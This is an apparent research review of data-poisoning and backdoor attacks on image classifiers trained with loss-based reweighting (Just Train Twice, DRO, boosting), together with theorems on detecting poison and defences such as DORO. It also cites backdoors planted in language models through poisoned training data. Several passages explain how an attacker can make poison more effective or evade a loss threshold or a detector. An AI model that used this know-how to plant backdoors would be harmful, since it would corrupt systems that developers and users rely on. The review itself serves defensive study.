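Training the first model for longer, so that it learns the poison and stops counting it as an error, did not work as a defense on Waterbirds. The attack's success rate was 45.7% when the first model stopped after 40 epochs, 20.4% after 60, 17.7% after 80, 23.4% after 100 and 29.5% after 200. The 40-epoch figure has a standard deviation of 31.5 points, and the differences among the rest are small compared with their spreads. Forcing the remaining poison into the selected set made little difference at any stopping point, so the first model was presumably still misclassifying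 nearly all the poison after 200 epochs.

Worst-group accuracy rose with longer training, from 65.3% at 40 epochs to 83.1% at 200. A developer who tuned this setting for the worst group would choose 200 epochs and still have a backdoor that worked almost 30% of the time.

The size of the network made a larger difference. The main experiments used ResNet-18, an image network with 18 layers. With ResNet-50, which has 50 layers, the Waterbirds backdoor had a success rate of 70.6 ± 13.8%, compared with 20.4% for the smaller network. With the poison excluded, the success rate was 0.9%. The attack was also more visible, since average accuracy fell from 90.2% to 76.2%. Stopping the first model's training at 200 epochs raised average accuracy to 86.7% and lowered the attack's success rate to 56.5 ± 21.2%. The researchers think the larger network has more capacity to learn the trigger.

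All of these networks had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A ResNet-50 that started from random parameters had a backdoor success rate of 34.5 ± 26.4% with extra weight on hard examples and 5.8% without it. It was the only network on which the backdoor did noticeably better than chance without the extra weight. But its average accuracy was only 64.0%, so few developers would use it.

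On Waterbirds, the attack was strongest with the smallest repetition factor λ, which is surprising because more copies should help the attacker.

| Copies of each selected image | Success, unmodified | Worst-group accuracy, unmodified | Average accuracy, unmodified | Average accuracy, poison excluded | Copies of poisoned pictures per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.6 ± 10.0% | 72.3% | 91.5% | 93.0% | about 950 |
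| 50 | 28.8 ± 6.6% | 79.6% | 91.9% | 92.6% | about 2,400 |
| 100 | 20.4 ± 5.9% | 78.0% | 86.7% | 91.0% | about 4,700 |
| 150 | 29.4 ± 34.4% | 64.6% | 73.2% | 84.3% | about 7,100 |

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. The last column, which is calculated from the number of poisoned pictures and the share that the method selected, suggests a reason. The training set has about 3,450 clean pictures of landbirds on land, the kind that the attacker mislabels, and most of them appear only once. At 20 copies, the clean pictures outnumber the poisoned ones by more than three to one. Classifying every landbird on land as a waterbird would increase the final model's loss, so it has to use the white square to fit the poisoned pictures. At 100 copies, the poisoned pictures outnumber the clean ones, and the model can lower its loss by predicting "waterbird" more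 often for landbirds on land, with or without a square. If it gets a picture wrong without the square, that picture doesn't count as a success for the backdoor.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Extra weight on the poison lowered average accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points at 20 and 50 copies, by 4.3 points at 100 and by 11.1 points at 150.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a similar effect without upweighting. They trained a small network on 500 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7, together with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of new, patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network almost never classified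 an unpatched digit as 7.

They explain this with a simple regression model. If every 0 to 4 in the training data has both a patch and the label 7, the network can fit the data by linking the label to either the patch or the shape of the digit, and a penalty on large parameters favours the shape. Clean digits without the patch rule out the shape, because they have the same shapes but different labels.

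The attack still fails with too much clean data or too little poison. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a language model to answer only in German, had it write lists of numbers, and paired those lists with the name Michael. They mixed these with ordinary lists, trained a second model on the mixture and tested how often it answered Michael in German. With 30,000 examples in total, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and zero when none or all of them were. In a third experiment, they trained a model to write like someone from the 19th century when the name Michael appeared. It did so in 77.3% of its answers with 600 poisoned examples, and in 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples out of the same total.

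A backdoor may therefore need enough poison for the model to learn it, and enough clean pictures for contrast that the trigger best explains the poisoned labels. Excluding the poison from the selected set would leave too little poison, and repeating it a hundred times might leave too little contrast. No one has tested this explanation on Just Train Twice, and one result fits it badly. At 2% poison and 100 copies, the poisoned pictures outnumber the clean landbirds on land by almost three to one, yet the backdoor succeeded in two of the three runs.

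### Why CelebA is easier to attack than Waterbirds

The CelebA and Waterbirds backdoor experiments both use 1% poison, but they differ in other ways besides their images. The two rows above the success rate are rough calculations from the settings and selection rates.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct poisoned images | 48 | 1,628 |
| Penalty on large parameters | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Copies of each selected image | 100 | 50 |
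| Epochs for the final model | up to 100 | up to 5 |
| Times the final model sees a poisoned image | up to 470,000 | up to 410,000 |
| Updates to the final model | up to 34,000 | up to 42,000 |
| Attack success rate | 20.4% | 97.7% |

The amount of exposure to the poison probably doesn't explain the jump. Souly and colleagues trained a language model on data with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%, and found that success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. When they put many poisoned examples in the same batch (the group of examples behind a single update), the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suggest that a model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data before it learns one. The two image experiments are close in both the number of poisoned examples seen and the number of updates that include them. At a batch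 size of 128, almost every update would include several poisoned pictures on both datasets.

These are upper limits, however, because the researchers kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. If that epoch came early on Waterbirds, the model would have seen much less poison than the table lists.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues favour the explanation that CelebA is larger and more varied. Findings from Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) support this. In *Pick Your Poison*, they studied how an attacker's choice of examples affects backdoors in language models. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. They point out that examples can be redundant, and that a poison set of identical copies of one strong example may be ineffective. Just Train Twice also produces identical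 copies, and on Waterbirds these show only 48 different poisoned birds.

A shortage of distinct images can't by itself explain the attack's 20% success rate on Waterbirds. With the same number of poisoned images, 48, the rate rose to 66.6% at 20 copies and to 70.6% with the larger network.

The number of poisoned images alone also doesn't explain the subpopulation attack's success rate well. On Waterbirds, 96 poisoned images produced a success rate of 31.4%, while on CelebA, 81 images produced 0.1% and 163 produced 1.7%. The results were much closer at the same poison rate, with 2% poison producing 31.4% on Waterbirds and 46.8% on CelebA. This attack has no trigger and works by outweighing the correctly labelled pictures of the target group, so it makes sense that the proportion matters more than the count. A backdoor could behave differently, as it did in the language models that Souly and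 colleagues tested. The CelebA backdoor results all use a single poison rate, so we can't tell from them whether the count or the proportion matters.

Network capacity doesn't explain the gap between the datasets, because both main experiments used ResNet-18. The effect of capacity on Waterbirds does show that the smaller network had difficulty learning the trigger there. The number of copies also explains little of the gap, since the success rate on Waterbirds was still only 28.8% at 50 copies, the number used for CelebA.

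The remaining possible explanation is the penalty on large parameters, which was ten times heavier on Waterbirds than on CelebA. A heavy penalty discourages a model from learning an exception that depends on one small feature. In the regression model of Clarke and colleagues, the penalty leads the model to fit a more general explanation instead of the trigger. The penalty would also be consistent with the stronger attack on ResNet-50 if a larger network can represent the white square with smaller changes to each parameter. But Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not vary the penalty on poisoned data. CelebA had both a lighter penalty and more distinct images than Waterbirds, so the separate effects of these two differences are unknown.

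## Can a training procedure tell poisoned examples from rare legitimate ones?

No training procedure can reliably tell poisoned examples from rare legitimate ones without some assumption about the data or the attack. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove a narrower result about methods that select examples by their loss. Under their theorem's conditions, poisoned examples usually have an even higher loss than minority examples, so a rule that gives extra weight to every example above a certain loss will include both.

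### The theorem

The theorem applies to tasks with two classes and a hidden binary attribute, as in Waterbirds and CelebA. The attacker flips the labels of examples from one group and leaves the inputs unchanged. A backdoor also adds a trigger to the inputs, so the theorem covers the white-square attack only approximately, and only as long as the square doesn't affect the first model's predictions.

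For each group g, let p(g) be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label. Let p\*(g) be the average probability that it gives to the false label, which is the one the attacker would attach to poison made from that group. The easiest group, m, is the one with the highest p(g), and the researchers assume that there is no tie. They also assume that

p(m) > p\*(g) for every group g

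and conclude that

p\*(m) < p(g) for every group g

If the attacker makes poison from the easiest group, the model assigns the poisoned examples' labels a lower average probability than it assigns the labels of any legitimate group, including the minority groups.

The model's probabilities for the two classes add up to 1, so p\*(g) = 1 − p(g). Subtracting both sides of the assumption from 1 gives 1 − p(m) < 1 − p\*(g), which is the conclusion.

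The conclusion therefore restates the assumption in another form, so it holds only if the assumption is true. For that, the model must be more confident when it is right about the easiest group than when it is wrong about the hardest one. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues justify the assumption by pointing out that an attacker can add only a few examples. But that limit isn't enough by itself, because a model can be confidently wrong about a minority group without any poison. On CelebA, the average losses suggest that the assumption holds by a small margin. The model gives the correct label a probability of about 93% for non-blond men, and it gives the wrong label about 85% for blond men.

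An average doesn't determine how two individual examples compare, so the theorem adds a condition on the spread. Pick one poisoned example and one legitimate example at random, independently of each other. Let μ_p and μ_c be the average probabilities that the model gives to the labels of poisoned and legitimate examples, and suppose that both probabilities have the same standard deviation σ. For any ε between 0 and 1, if

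σ ≤ ½ × √(1/√(1 − ε) − 1) × (μ_c − μ_p)

then the poisoned example has the higher loss with a probability above 1 − ε.

To prove this, take the midpoint between the two averages, and let d be the distance from the midpoint to either one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the given label, so a lower probability means a higher loss. If the poisoned example falls below the midpoint and the legitimate one above it, the poisoned example has the higher loss. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a quantity strays far from its average in one direction: it lies d or more above its average with a probability of at most σ² / (σ² + d²), and the same limit applies below the average. Each example is therefore on its expected side of the midpoint with a probability of at least d² / (σ² + d²). Because the examples are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

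probability that the poison has the higher loss > (d² / (σ² + d²))²

Setting the right-hand side to 1 − ε and solving for σ gives the condition in the theorem.

### How often the condition holds

For ε = 0.1, the standard deviation must be below about 0.116 times the gap between the two averages. Suppose the model assigns an average probability of 0.05 to the labels of poisoned examples and 0.30 to the labels of minority examples. The gap is 0.25, so the standard deviation can be at most about 0.029. The table gives the limit for other values of ε and for a gap of 0.08. The CelebA losses imply a gap of roughly that size between poison made from non-blond men and the minority group of blond men.

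| Guaranteed probability that the poison has the higher loss | Largest σ, as a multiple of the gap | Largest σ for a gap of 0.25 | Largest σ for a gap of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.035 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 95% | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 90% | 0.116 | 0.029 | 0.009 |
| 75% | 0.197 | 0.049 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 0.322 | 0.080 | 0.026 |

Real minority groups probably vary more than this. On CelebA, the first model misclassified 96.7% of the blond men, so it gave the correct label a probability of at least 0.5 for the other 3.3%. If the group's average is about 0.15, those images alone raise the standard deviation to at least 0.06, about seven times the limit for a 90% guarantee. With that spread, the theorem guarantees only that the poison has the higher loss at least about 8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. This is a rough estimate, because the losses come from training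 without poison and the 96.7% from training with it.

The two standard deviations are unlikely to be equal either. The poison has the same spread as the easiest group, where most probabilities are close to 1, while a minority group usually contains both easy and hard images. This matters less, because the proof also works with two different standard deviations, though the formula is slightly longer.

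But poison can still have the higher loss when the condition fails, because Cantelli's inequality allows for the worst possible distribution and most distributions are less extreme. If both sets of probabilities followed a bell curve, a standard deviation as large as 0.55 times the gap would still give 90%, and that is nearly five times the theorem's limit. The theorem explains why poison can have the higher loss, but the experiments are better evidence that it does. Just Train Twice selected a slightly larger share of the poison than of the smallest group, which suggests that the predicted order is common.

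### Could a method ignore the very highest losses?

The theorem is evidence against a rule with a single loss threshold. But in the theorem, poisoned examples have higher losses than minority examples, so it doesn't rule out a rule with a second, higher threshold that excludes the examples with the highest losses.

In the example with averages of 0.05 and 0.30, the midpoint is 0.175, which corresponds to a loss of 1.74. The model misclassifies an example when its loss is above 0.69. A method that gave extra weight only to examples with losses between 0.69 and 1.74 would leave out at least 94% of the poison and keep at least 92% of the minority group. The probability in the theorem is also the area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a score separates two sets, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. An AUC above 0.9 would make the loss a good poison detector.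 The theorem's guarantee is therefore strongest when a developer could use the loss to remove the poison, provided they knew where to put the upper threshold.

This solution works less well when the two sets of probabilities overlap. If both followed bell curves with a standard deviation equal to the gap between their means, a threshold at the midpoint would remove 69% of the poison and 31% of the minority group. Raising the threshold would let more poison through, and lowering it would remove more of the minority examples the method is meant to help.

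Clean-label poison avoids the upper threshold. The theorem doesn't cover it, because its labels are correct. If the attacker makes the poison from images of waterbirds on land, its loss should be close to the rest of that group's, so there is no reason to expect it to be the highest.

An attacker who expects an upper threshold can also choose different pictures. The theorem covers only poison made from the easiest group, but the CelebA backdoor also worked well with blond women labelled "not blond". Their average loss with the correct label was 0.79, or a probability of about 45%. The false label would therefore get about 55%, or a loss of about 0.6. Individual images vary, so the first model would misclassify some of this poison and select it, but much of the selected poison would probably have a lower loss than the average blond man, at 1.90. An upper threshold low enough to exclude that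 poison would also exclude most of the blond men.

### Rare examples can be useful or useless

A training procedure can't tell from a single unusual example whether it is worth learning. A developer might find a better signal than the loss, but it would have the same problem if it were also based on one example at a time.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles. Most subpopulations are rare, and some appear only once in a training set of n examples. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, a model that memorises its one example will probably do better on other examples from that subpopulation. If the subpopulation is far rarer, memorising the example brings almost no benefit. The two cases look the same in the training set, so a model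 can't get the benefit of memorising the useful examples without memorising the useless ones too.

Feldman calculates the cost of not doing so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

Here τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. Suppose there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of each subpopulation is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the examples would then be the only ones from their subpopulations, and a model that didn't fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

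Mislabelled examples are sometimes hard to tell from rare legitimate ones. When an example has no close relatives in the data, the model has no better guide than the example's label, even if that label is wrong. When an example comes from a well-represented subpopulation, the model can infer the correct label from the others, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation research, makes the broader claim that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare subpopulations. Feldman's argument supports this only for mislabelled examples with few relatives.

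A landbird with a white square and the label "waterbird" could fit either case. Its label is plainly wrong compared with those of thousands of other landbirds on land, but it matches the labels of the other 47 pictures that have a white square. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on how the learning algorithm represents the data and need not match human categories, so a model that treats the square as important could represent the poison as a small, consistent subpopulation.

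Later work mostly supports the theory. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cites supporting experiments on images and text, but notes that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features. If so, discarding unusual examples harms generalisation even more than Feldman calculated.

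The dependence on a few examples also helps an attacker. *Fragile Giants* (2024) studies an idealised learner whose prediction for each subpopulation depends only on the training examples from that subpopulation. An attacker who controls those examples can control the prediction, which may take very few examples if the subpopulation is rare. The paper hypothesises that larger models are more exposed because they can memorise more. Results from Jagielski and colleagues fit this. With one poisoned example for each genuine one in the target subpopulation, their attack cut accuracy on the five worst-affected CIFAR-10 subpopulations by an average of 32.7 points on a small network and 61.6 points on a large one. The large network had also been pretrained on ImageNet, so size may not be the only cause.

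### Every defence needs an assumption

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, similarly argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nothing in the data itself marks it as malicious. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made a model trained on these images more likely to classify it as a cat. But an honest contributor might have supplied pictures of cats in hats, which are unusual and correctly labelled.

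Some backdoors arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer". A detector without information about the attack has no basis for flagging a white square planted as a trigger but not the antlers.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must assume something about the data or the attack, and they describe how common assumptions can fail.

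| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the model's internal representation | An attacker who knows about the defence can design poison that lies among the clean examples |
| The trigger has a particular form, for example a small one | A hat can be large and still look natural |
| Poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones | Some clean-label poison does not fit this description |
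| Features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features appear in only a few examples |

Feldman describes the last failure, which matters most for minority groups. A model that doesn't learn patterns that appear in only a few training examples is hard to poison with a few examples, but it also won't learn from rare legitimate ones, such as a few photos of blond men.

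Their own proposal assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. In each of eight tests on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data. The measure separated poisoned from clean examples with an AUC of at least 0.97 in seven tests and 0.61 in the other. In that test, 5% of the data was poisoned, and half of the poisoned examples were already enough to teach the models the trigger, so one more made no difference. Training on smaller random subsets raised the AUC to 0.99.

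The assumption is reasonable when ordinary training learns the trigger, since a working backdoor must have a strong effect somewhere. It is less convincing for poison that works only after a method gives it extra weight. Under ordinary training, that trigger might be a weak feature, and the features of a small minority group could be stronger.

### A formal limit on detection

In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove a limit on detecting whether a training set contains a backdoor. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for any detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector can see all the training data and knows exactly how likely every clean example is, and even if the clean and poisoned data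 hardly overlap.

When the number of possible examples is finite, guaranteeing a detector's error rate requires an enormous training set. To keep the error rate at 10% for every attack on images like those in CIFAR-10, the detector would need at least 10^3697 training images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Such a guarantee is feasible only for very small tables of data with few possible rows.

The theorem is about deciding whether there is any poison, but it also limits methods that try to find individual poisoned examples, because a method that could always find them would also reveal whether there were any.

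Pichler and colleagues also show how an attacker can evade their simple detector, which reduces each example to one number and checks whether those numbers follow the expected distribution. An attacker who knows the formula can flip an example's label and shift its input so that the distribution stays the same. With about half of 150 examples poisoned, the test did not detect the poisoning, although the classifier's decision boundary had moved.

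These are worst-case results, so a detector may still catch a particular attack on, for example, photographs of birds. Pichler and colleagues accept that some detectors work well in specific settings. But the results show that stopping known attacks doesn't guarantee that a detector will stop an attacker who designs poison to evade it.

### Some signals work better than the loss

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, found a signal that often separates mislabelled examples from rare ones. They split the training data in half and trained a network on one half until it classified every example correctly. They then continued training on the other half and recorded when the network began to misclassify each example from the first half. It forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones more slowly. On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the labels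 changed at random, forgetting time identified the mislabelled examples with an AUC of 0.94, while measures from the first round of training had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.90.

So a training procedure can use more than difficulty during ordinary training, because mislabelled and rare examples can behave differently later. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the method assumes that the second half contains enough correctly labelled examples to overturn the wrong labels. In the synthetic test, all the mislabelled examples came from common groups, where correctly labelled examples are plentiful.

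That assumption could fail for backdoor poison, because the poisoned examples share a trigger. If the attacker's examples are spread over the whole dataset, about half of them will be in the second half, where training on them would reinforce the network's response to the trigger. Using a second half known to be free of poison might avoid this, but the developer would already need to have a large trusted dataset.

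### What extra information would help

Four kinds of information could help a developer tell poison from minority examples, and each has limits:

- **Trusted examples** show what clean data looks like. In the worst case that Pichler and colleagues analyse, no number of them is enough. They are enough if the possible distributions are limited in such a way that a detector can learn to recognise outliers from clean samples, and if an ideal detector could tell the two apart. The trusted set also has to include minority groups, or their members will look like outliers too. A random sample of 1,000 Waterbirds images would contain only about 12 waterbirds on land.
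- **Group labels** show which examples belong to a minority group, but only if someone also checks the class label. Otherwise, a landbird on land with the false label "waterbird" goes straight into the group of waterbirds on land.
- **Provenance**, meaning a record of who supplied each example, can distinguish pictures that look the same. Fifty odd pictures from one new contributor are more suspicious than fifty from contributors with a long record, although an attacker may be able to use several accounts.
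- **Knowledge of the trigger type** lets the developer search for something specific. If the detector knows the distribution of the poisoned examples as well as the clean ones, Pichler and colleagues show that the problem becomes a standard statistical test, with a known best solution. But a search for small white squares won't find a hat.

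## What happens when weight follows loss, and does discarding the worst losses help?

When an example's training weight rises with its loss, poison that makes up 1% of the data can receive 10% or more of the total weight. Discarding the examples with the highest losses removes that weight only if the poison is among them. Just Train Twice selects once which examples to repeat, while other methods keep adjusting the weights during training.

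The main family of such methods is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the loss under the worst reweighting of the data within some limit. GEORGE uses a version that reweights whole groups. Without groups, DRO reweights individual examples, and the worst reweighting gives more weight to those with the highest losses.

### How much weight a little poison can hold

The simplest case is conditional value at risk (CVaR):

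CVaR = average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples

In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) explain why this helps minority groups. If a group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, its average loss can't be higher than the CVaR, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. Lowering the CVaR therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst group's loss, and the developer needs only a rough idea of the smallest group's size.

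The poison's share of the weight follows from the same definition. Out of n examples, αn are in the worst fraction, or tail. Each of those has a weight of 1/(αn), and the rest have none. If poison makes up a fraction ε of the data and all of it falls in the tail, its total weight is

εn × 1/(αn) = ε/α

If ε is larger than α, the poison can fill the whole tail.

| Tail fraction α | Largest weight share, 0.1% poison | Largest weight share, 1% poison |
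|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2% | 20% |
| 1% | 10% | 100% |

Setting α to the size of a very small group exposes the model most. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA. With α at 0.9%, poison making up 1% of the data would push all of them out of the tail if its loss were higher than theirs. In practice, a larger α works better. Zhai and colleagues used an α of 10% for CVaR on CelebA because it performed best, although the smallest of their 16 overlapping groups had only about 0.8% of the images. At that setting, 1% poison can receive 10% of the weight, about as much as under Just Train Twice.

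Another common version, χ²-DRO, limits how much the weights can vary overall. When the developer sets that limit to protect a group of size α, the definition implies that the poison's share can reach

ε + (1/α − 1) × √(ε(1 − ε))

With 1% poison and an α of 30%, the value that Zhai and colleagues used for χ²-DRO on CelebA, the poison can take up to about 24% of the weight under χ²-DRO, compared with 3.3% under CVaR. With an α of 10%, the maximum under χ²-DRO is about 91%. The poison would reach these shares only if its losses were far above all the others.

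These shares also describe only one moment in training, so they don't translate directly into an attack success rate. Unlike Just Train Twice, CVaR gives a poisoned picture no weight once its loss drops out of the tail. A model that learned the white square early would stop training on the poisoned pictures, and would resume only if it began to forget the square.

In some models, extra weight makes almost no lasting difference. Zhai (2025), in *Contextures*, studies linear models and very wide neural networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. If the weights meet certain conditions, including that every example keeps some weight, reweighted training ends with nearly the same model as ordinary training. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it makes the model fit the training data noticeably worse. Without such a penalty, the model would fit the poison with or without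 extra weight. CVaR can fall outside these conditions because it gives most examples no weight, but the result suggests that weight shares matter most when a penalty or early stopping keeps the model from fitting its training data closely, as in Just Train Twice.

### Boosting compounds the weight

AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, trains a sequence of simple classifiers and combines their votes. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that one can view AdaBoost as DRO with a limit based on KL divergence, another measure of how far the weights have moved.

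Let e be the weighted error in one round, meaning the share of the total weight on examples that the round's classifier gets wrong. That classifier receives a vote of

½ × ln((1 − e) / e)

AdaBoost then multiplies the weight of each misclassified example by exp(vote), and the weight of each correctly classified one by exp(−vote). In one round, the weight of a misclassified example relative to a correctly classified one therefore grows by a factor of (1 − e)/e, where e is the weighted error. If e is 0.3, the factor is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. After five such rounds, an example that every classifier missed has about 69 times (2.33⁵) the weight of one that every classifier got right.

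The poison's share of the total weight grows more slowly, because some clean examples also gain weight. After AdaBoost rescales the weights to add up to 1, a misclassified example's weight has grown by a factor of 1/(2e) per round, where e is the classifier's weighted error. If e is 0.3, the factor is 1.67, and poison that starts at 1% and is misclassified every time reaches 12.9% after five rounds and 35.7% after seven. After seven rounds, the next classifier can't have a weighted error of 0.3 unless it predicts the attacker's labels for some of the poison, so a sequence of simple classifiers that doesn't fit the poison at first will eventually have to fit some of it.

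### Random label noise can defeat convex boosters

Researchers noticed in the 1990s that AdaBoost could do badly on noisy data, and usually attributed this to its exponential weights. Later algorithms such as LogitBoost and MadaBoost used gentler weights, but Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that these don't remove the problem.

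Their theorem covers boosters that minimise a convex potential function, which is a smooth, convex penalty that never rises as the model becomes more confident in the label and approaches zero at high confidence. For any such function, and any rate of random label flips above zero and below one half, there is a small dataset that a booster can classify perfectly without noise, but half of which it misclassifies when labels are flipped at that rate.

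The dataset has four examples, each described by two numbers, and all of them have the label "positive":

- One "large margin" example at (1, 0).
- Two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small positive number.
- One "puller" at (γ, 5γ).

The first number is positive for every example, so a rule that uses only that number is always right. Without noise, the booster can increase its vote for that rule without limit. With noise, some copies of the large margin example are labeled "negative", and a large vote would produce a large loss on them, which keeps the vote small. The other three examples lie close to zero, so a small vote gives them scores near zero, and the booster can lower its total loss by voting for the second number instead. This lowers the loss on the puller more than it raises the loss on the penalizers, because the puller's second number is five times the size of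 theirs.

For example, with AdaBoost's potential function, 10% noise and a γ of 0.01, minimising the total potential gives a vote of about 1.1 to the first number and about 10 to the second. Each penalizer then scores about 0.01 × 1.1 − 0.01 × 10, or −0.09, so the model classifies both as negative.

Long and Servedio also proved that these boosters still fail with early stopping or a limit on the total size of the votes. But the theorem shows only that, for each booster and noise rate, some dataset makes the booster fail. It doesn't show how often real data look like this. The noise is also random rather than chosen by an attacker, but the damage comes from wrong labels on examples that the correct rule classifies with high confidence, and these examples also make the best poison for Just Train Twice.

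Experiments on a larger version of the problem support the explanation. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) reports that LogitBoost gave relatively large weights to the mislabelled large margin examples and pullers, and a small weight to each penalizer. It also proposes an alternative booster for such data. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) gives experimental evidence that BrownBoost, which uses a non-convex potential function, withstands random label noise. A non-convex function can level off, so the booster can give little weight to examples that it keeps getting wrong.

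In *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), Mansour, Nock and Williamson showed that the failure also occurs with losses that treat the two classes differently, which the original theorem didn't cover. They then designed a convex booster that can build several kinds of model. On the same noisy data, it can fail when it builds a linear model, but it learns the best possible predictor when it builds decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers. Their conference paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023), concludes that the linear model class causes the failure.

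This reply offers little protection against a backdoor. In Long and Servedio's data, most of the labels at each point are correct, so a flexible model can follow the majority at each point. But nearly all landbirds with a white square carry the attacker's label, so a flexible model can follow the majority there and learn the wrong label.

A loss can also remove the extra weight on errors altogether. The "unhinged" loss, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015, does this by rewarding extra confidence equally on examples that the model gets right and wrong. Random label noise doesn't change the accuracy of the best linear model under this loss. But in *The perils of being unhinged* (2021), Long and Servedio constructed a simple, noise-free dataset on which that model misclassifies half of the examples, although another linear model could classify them all correctly. They add that AdaBoost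 can turn weak classifiers into a strong one because it puts extra weight on misclassified examples. The unhinged loss has still worked reasonably well on natural data, so the harm from removing the extra weight depends on the task.

### Discarding the worst losses first

Zhai and colleagues first showed how much ordinary outliers disturb DRO. They trained a small neural network on the 5,049 training examples in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They compared ordinary training with CVaR and χ²-DRO, measuring accuracy on four overlapping groups: white defendants, other defendants, men and women. Both kinds of DRO were less accurate than ordinary training, on average and on the worst group. Their accuracy also fluctuated during training even though their loss fell steadily, which showed that the optimisation was working.

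The researchers then trained an ordinary model, deleted the 200 training examples with the highest loss, and repeated this until they had deleted 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, DRO became stable and outperformed ordinary training. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, DRO became inaccurate and unstable again, while the results of ordinary training changed only slightly.

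The label flips give clearer evidence because the researchers knew which labels were wrong. The deleted examples may not all have been outliers. Ordinary training gave an error rate of about 31% on the COMPAS test set, so many of them may just have been hard to predict. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't identify the outliers exactly.

Their remedy is distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which ignores the very worst losses and gives extra weight to the next worst. They assume that the training data are a mixture

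training data = (1 − ε) × clean data + ε × outliers

where the outliers can be anything. DORO then minimises

DORO loss = smallest DRO loss on any (1 − ε) share of the training data

For CVaR, this means dropping the fraction ε with the highest losses and averaging over the worst α of what is left. With ε at 1% and α at 10%, the examples that count are those between the top 1% and the top 10.9%. At each step, the algorithm does this within a batch:

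1. Compute the loss on every example in the batch and sort the losses.
2. Drop the fraction ε with the highest losses, rounded down to a whole number of examples.
3. Calculate the DRO loss on the rest and update the model to reduce it.

The main experiments used COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds, a collection of 269,038 online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The researchers ran each method ten times on COMPAS and CelebA and five times on CivilComments-Wilds. They chose α, ε and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data, with 95% confidence intervals.

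| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments-Wilds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1% | 68.3 ± 1.8% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

DORO had the higher worst-group accuracy in every comparison, but several intervals overlap. The largest gain was almost six points, for CVaR on CelebA. Zhai and colleagues write that DORO also improved average accuracy throughout, but average accuracy with χ²-DRO on CelebA fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, a difference that may be due to chance.

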